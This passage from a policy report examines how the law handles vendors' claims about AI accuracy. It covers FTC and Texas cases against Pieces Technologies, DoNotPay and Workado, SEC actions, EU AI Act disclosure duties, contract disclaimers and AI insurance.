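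On 22 September, 19 days after publishing its card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because a test had been misconfigured, and it recorded the change in a log at the top. It also rewrote parts of the alignment section, possibly in response to readers' complaints, to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. The log is better than silent edits, but a hospital that read the card before the correction would have seen the wrong health scores.

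Developers have also become less open by one measure. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades them out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from new criteria and newly included companies. The index found developers especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what happens as a result, which is the information an integrator most needs.

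Much of both cards is about weapons, hacking and models that evade control, partly because laws in California and the EU require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks. This material makes the cards long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, covers a 319-page card, and the reviewer, who makes a tradition of reading each new card, admits to skipping parts. A manager at an insurance company is unlikely to read one more thoroughly. There is little evidence on whether integrators change their plans after reading a card, and these two contain few numbers they could use in a plan.

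### The seller needs evidence first

American consumer law regulates claims more directly. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long held that a seller deceives people if it makes a factual claim about a product without already having a reasonable basis for it. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, with a phrase such as "tests show", the seller needs at least that proof. To decide how much evidence other claims need, the FTC considers what experts in the field would expect, how much harm a false claim would do, how much good a true one would do, and what the evidence would cost to produce.

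This makes false claims much easier to challenge. A regulator can ask the company for its tests instead of measuring the chatbot's true error rate, which could take thousands of graded answers. A company that advertised 95% accuracy without testing anything has broken the rule even if the figure turns out to be right.

A seller must have evidence for its claims but does not have to publish it. A law firm that doubts a "hallucination-free" slogan has no right to see the study behind it and must rely on a regulator to request it.

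### One hallucination in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, and the Texas Attorney General investigated that claim under the state's deceptive trade practices law.

Pieces Technologies had earlier announced a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, after writing a million summaries for more than 72,000 patients. The rate it later claimed was a hundred times lower. By the time of the settlement in September 2024, the company had produced over 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, they would contain at most about 54 severe hallucinations under the later claim, but up to 5,400 under the earlier one.

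By the rule of three, showing that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000 requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding none. At ten minutes each, that would take a clinician 50,000 hours. Pieces had people supervising the output and software that looked for errors, so it may have counted errors in a way that took less clinician time. In that case, the result depends on what those checks could detect and how Pieces defined "severe".

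The attorney general's office concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" but didn't announce a measured rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and complained that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. Without a published measurement, outsiders can't tell whether the figures were accurate.

State law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes what it agreed to do instead. For five years, whenever the company advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must either explain what the measure means and how Pieces calculated it, or hire an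 independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations, risks to patients and misuses that make errors more likely.

These terms could change what a hospital believes. A buyer who learns how Pieces defines "severe" can judge whether a wrong drug dose counts, and one who learns the method can repeat it on its own patients. The audit option is weaker because it could give a hospital a reassuring conclusion without the method. Rangel (2024) reports in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the state also planned periodic monitoring until 2029, although it can end the agreement after as little as one year if Pieces asks.

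A week before the settlement, Pieces had announced $25 million in new funding, and two health systems were among the prominent investors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Investors can demand documents that an ordinary customer never sees, but they also have a reason to hope that the figures are true.

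### A robot lawyer and a 98% detector

DoNotPay sold consumers subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The company advertised that customers could use the service to sue for assault without a lawyer and to produce valid legal documents. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's and hadn't employed lawyers to assess the quality.

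According to the FTC, DoNotPay had no evidence for the claim. The company settled for $193,000. The final order, issued in early 2025, also required it to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 of the limits of its legal features, and barred it from claiming to perform like a lawyer without evidence. By then, some of those customers had been relying on its documents for more than three years.

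Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. A coin toss would average 50%. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing.

As with Epic's first sepsis model, the advertised figure may have been right under conditions that many buyers didn't share. If a teacher believes the figure, they could accuse a student of cheating based on a result close to chance.

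Workado didn't have to pay anything. Under the order, which became final in August 2025, it needs reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim and must keep that evidence. It also had to email customers about the settlement and must send compliance reports to the FTC for several years.

Workado's case did the most of the three to correct beliefs, because the public got a number to replace the false one. A customer who hears that DoNotPay had no tests knows to be suspicious but still doesn't know how good its documents are.

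All three remedies were mild. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, though it can seek over $50,000 for each violation of an existing order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the route the agency had often used to get refunds. A seller that cares only about money may therefore earn the most by exaggerating until someone objects and then stopping. The main deterrent for most sellers is probably the publicity, legal fees and years of compliance reporting, which matter more to a company that hopes to sell to hospitals than to one that doesn't plan to stay in business.

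### The Commission since 2025

The FTC has enforced the evidence rule under two administrations, bringing the DoNotPay case under President Biden and announcing the Workado settlement under President Trump. In August 2025, it also sued Air AI over deceptive promises to small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has become more reluctant to hold companies responsible for what others might do with their tools. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce fake product reviews. The administration had told the agency, in its AI Action Plan, to review past cases that might burden AI innovation. Rytr's case wasn't about an inflated capability claim, so the rule applied to Workado, that companies need evidence for such claims, still stands. But an agency that wants to avoid burdening AI companies may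 also open fewer investigations, which would make that rule less effective.

States can fill part of the gap with lawsuits. Kite (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* that Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law in October 2026, alleging deceptive marketing about safety and a failure to protect young users. No court has ruled on these allegations, which concern ChatGPT's safety for teenagers more than its accuracy.

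Ken Paxton, the attorney general who brought the case, was running for the US Senate with financial backing from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). That connection doesn't make the lawsuit's claims false, but enforcement that depends on who holds office is a poor guide for a vendor that wants to know how much evidence it needs.

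### Claims made to investors

Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has applied it to claims about AI several times. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had overstated their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, had told investors the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, when most orders needed a person's help.

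In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million on the claim that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers abroad completed the purchases by hand and that the automation rate was effectively zero.

These cases protect people who buy shares, and a restaurant chain benefits only if it reads the same documents as investors. Those documents are worth reading because companies tend to be more careful when investors can sue. Tesla, for example, tells investors in a footnote that its cars aren't autonomous, which is blunter than much of what its customers have heard. An integrator considering a publicly traded vendor can compare the risk section of the vendor's annual report with the vendor's sales brochure for free.

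### What European law requires sellers to say

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American rule by requiring certain sellers to give customers information even if they make no claims. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or form part of certain medical devices. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, which is usually the company this report calls the vendor. It uses "deployer" for the organisation that uses the system, which is usually the one this report calls the integrator.

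The provider of a high-risk system has to supply instructions that state:

- what the system is for
- how accurate it is, by which measure, and what accuracy the deployer can expect
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy
- where appropriate, how it performs for the specific groups of people it will be used on
- what kind of input data it needs, and how people should oversee it

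If Epic had sold its first sepsis model under such a rule, an AUROC alone would hardly have been enough, and hospitals could have asked why the instructions didn't mention that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. But a provider can disclose only circumstances it knows about or could foresee, and Epic thought its definition of sepsis was sound.

The deployer has duties too. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and make sure that the input data it controls suits the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, report serious problems and keep the logs for at least six months. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But it sets no minimum time for a review, so even an aware overseer may have too little time to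 check the output.

Raji and colleagues singled out an early draft of the Act, along with American guidance on AI in medical devices, as rare policies that didn't assume AI works. Breaking these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duties are useful to a deployer because it receives the information before using the system.

The high-risk duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An integrator's supplier may therefore not yet have to hand over these instructions, and the integrator may have to ask for them in the contract.

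Since August 2025, a separate rule has required developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. This rule covers far more products than the high-risk rules do, but the documentation describes the model in general, so it has the same weakness as a system card.

Many of the failures in earlier sections would fall outside the high-risk rules. An airline's customer service chatbot normally isn't high-risk. A research tool that a law firm uses to write briefs isn't either, because the Act's category for the justice system covers courts. Cars come under their own safety legislation.

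### "As is"

Sellers often disclaim their advertised promises in the contract. Under a typical agreement for an AI service, the seller supplies it "as is", tells the customer to check the output, and limits its own liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a clinic pays $60,000 a year for a system whose errors cost it $500,000. The clinic could recover at most $60,000, and the "as is" clause may leave it with nothing.

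Such clauses bind the clinic but not its patients. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt regardless of any agreement it had with the chatbot's supplier. The integrator therefore pays for errors in a model it didn't build and can't inspect. This is partly reasonable, because the integrator decides what to use the model for and how much to check its output. A developer that charges a few cents per answer also can't sensibly insure every hospital that might rely on its answers.

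A liability cap mostly determines who pays for losses. It can also inform an attentive buyer, because the vendor's lawyers have to decide which claims the company will guarantee. If a vendor advertises 99% accuracy but guarantees no level of accuracy in the contract, the buyer has some reason to doubt the figure. The buyer can easily test how far the vendor believes it by asking to have it written into the contract.

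Some vendors agree to guarantee their accuracy by contract. Pieces Technologies offered such a guarantee when its advertised hallucination rate was still under 0.1%. This gives the vendor a reason to measure its error rate, but the guarantee's value depends on how the contract defines its terms. A hospital would also need to know who counts the hallucinations, because a vendor that does its own counting and misses 70% of them can break the guarantee without having to pay.

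A new EU product liability directive will limit what sellers can exclude. From 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and people injured by defective software can claim from its maker without proving negligence, whatever the contract says. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. Someone harmed by a hospital's software could use it, but PocketOS couldn't, because the data it lost was business data. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

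Insurers are divided over whether to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. An integrator whose policy has this exclusion may not learn of it until after an accident. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

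The Armilla model is the most promising of these for correcting beliefs, because someone with money at stake measures the system before the integrator depends on it. A high premium gives the integrator a reason to ask why before it cancels its own checks. A plain exclusion is less informative, because it applies equally to good and bad systems and shows customers only that the insurer finds generative AI hard to price. Insurers still have little claims history, and an insured company might check less because someone else will pay.

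### Would more disclosure help?

Critics of disclosure point out that hardly anyone reads it. In one study of online software shops, only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Busy managers will be no more likely to read a 200-page system card. A notice also does little good when people have to ignore it to use the product, as with the New York chatbot's warning.

A disclosure can work even if few people read it. One reporter used archived web pages to expose the changes in OpenAI's figures, and two researchers noticed the missing sample size. Rival vendors also read each other's claims carefully. A company that has to write down its method may discover that it doesn't have one. DoNotPay, for example, would have struggled to explain how it had compared its chatbot with a lawyer.

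A more serious problem is that an accurate average can mislead a careful reader. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, did much better at some hospitals than at others. Publishing separate figures helps where such differences are known. If Workado had done this for academic and ordinary text, a teacher could have used the right figure. Where the differences are unknown, the vendor's test method is more useful than its result. No rule can make the vendor run the test on every hospital's records, but a hospital that knows which patients, definition of sepsis and threshold the vendor used can do so itself.

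Strict duties may also favour large companies. If an independent audit costs $200,000, it takes 0.02% of revenue from a vendor that earns $1 billion a year, but 10% from one that earns $2 million. The large vendor could then keep its customers even with a worse product. European lawmakers tried to reduce this advantage by allowing small companies simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but those companies still have to do the testing.

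The American evidence rule works better here because bolder claims require more evidence. A start-up can't afford to check 300,000 summaries, but it can pay a clinician for 50 hours to check 300, then advertise exactly what the check found. That result could be more useful to a hospital than a claim of "less than 1 per 100,000".
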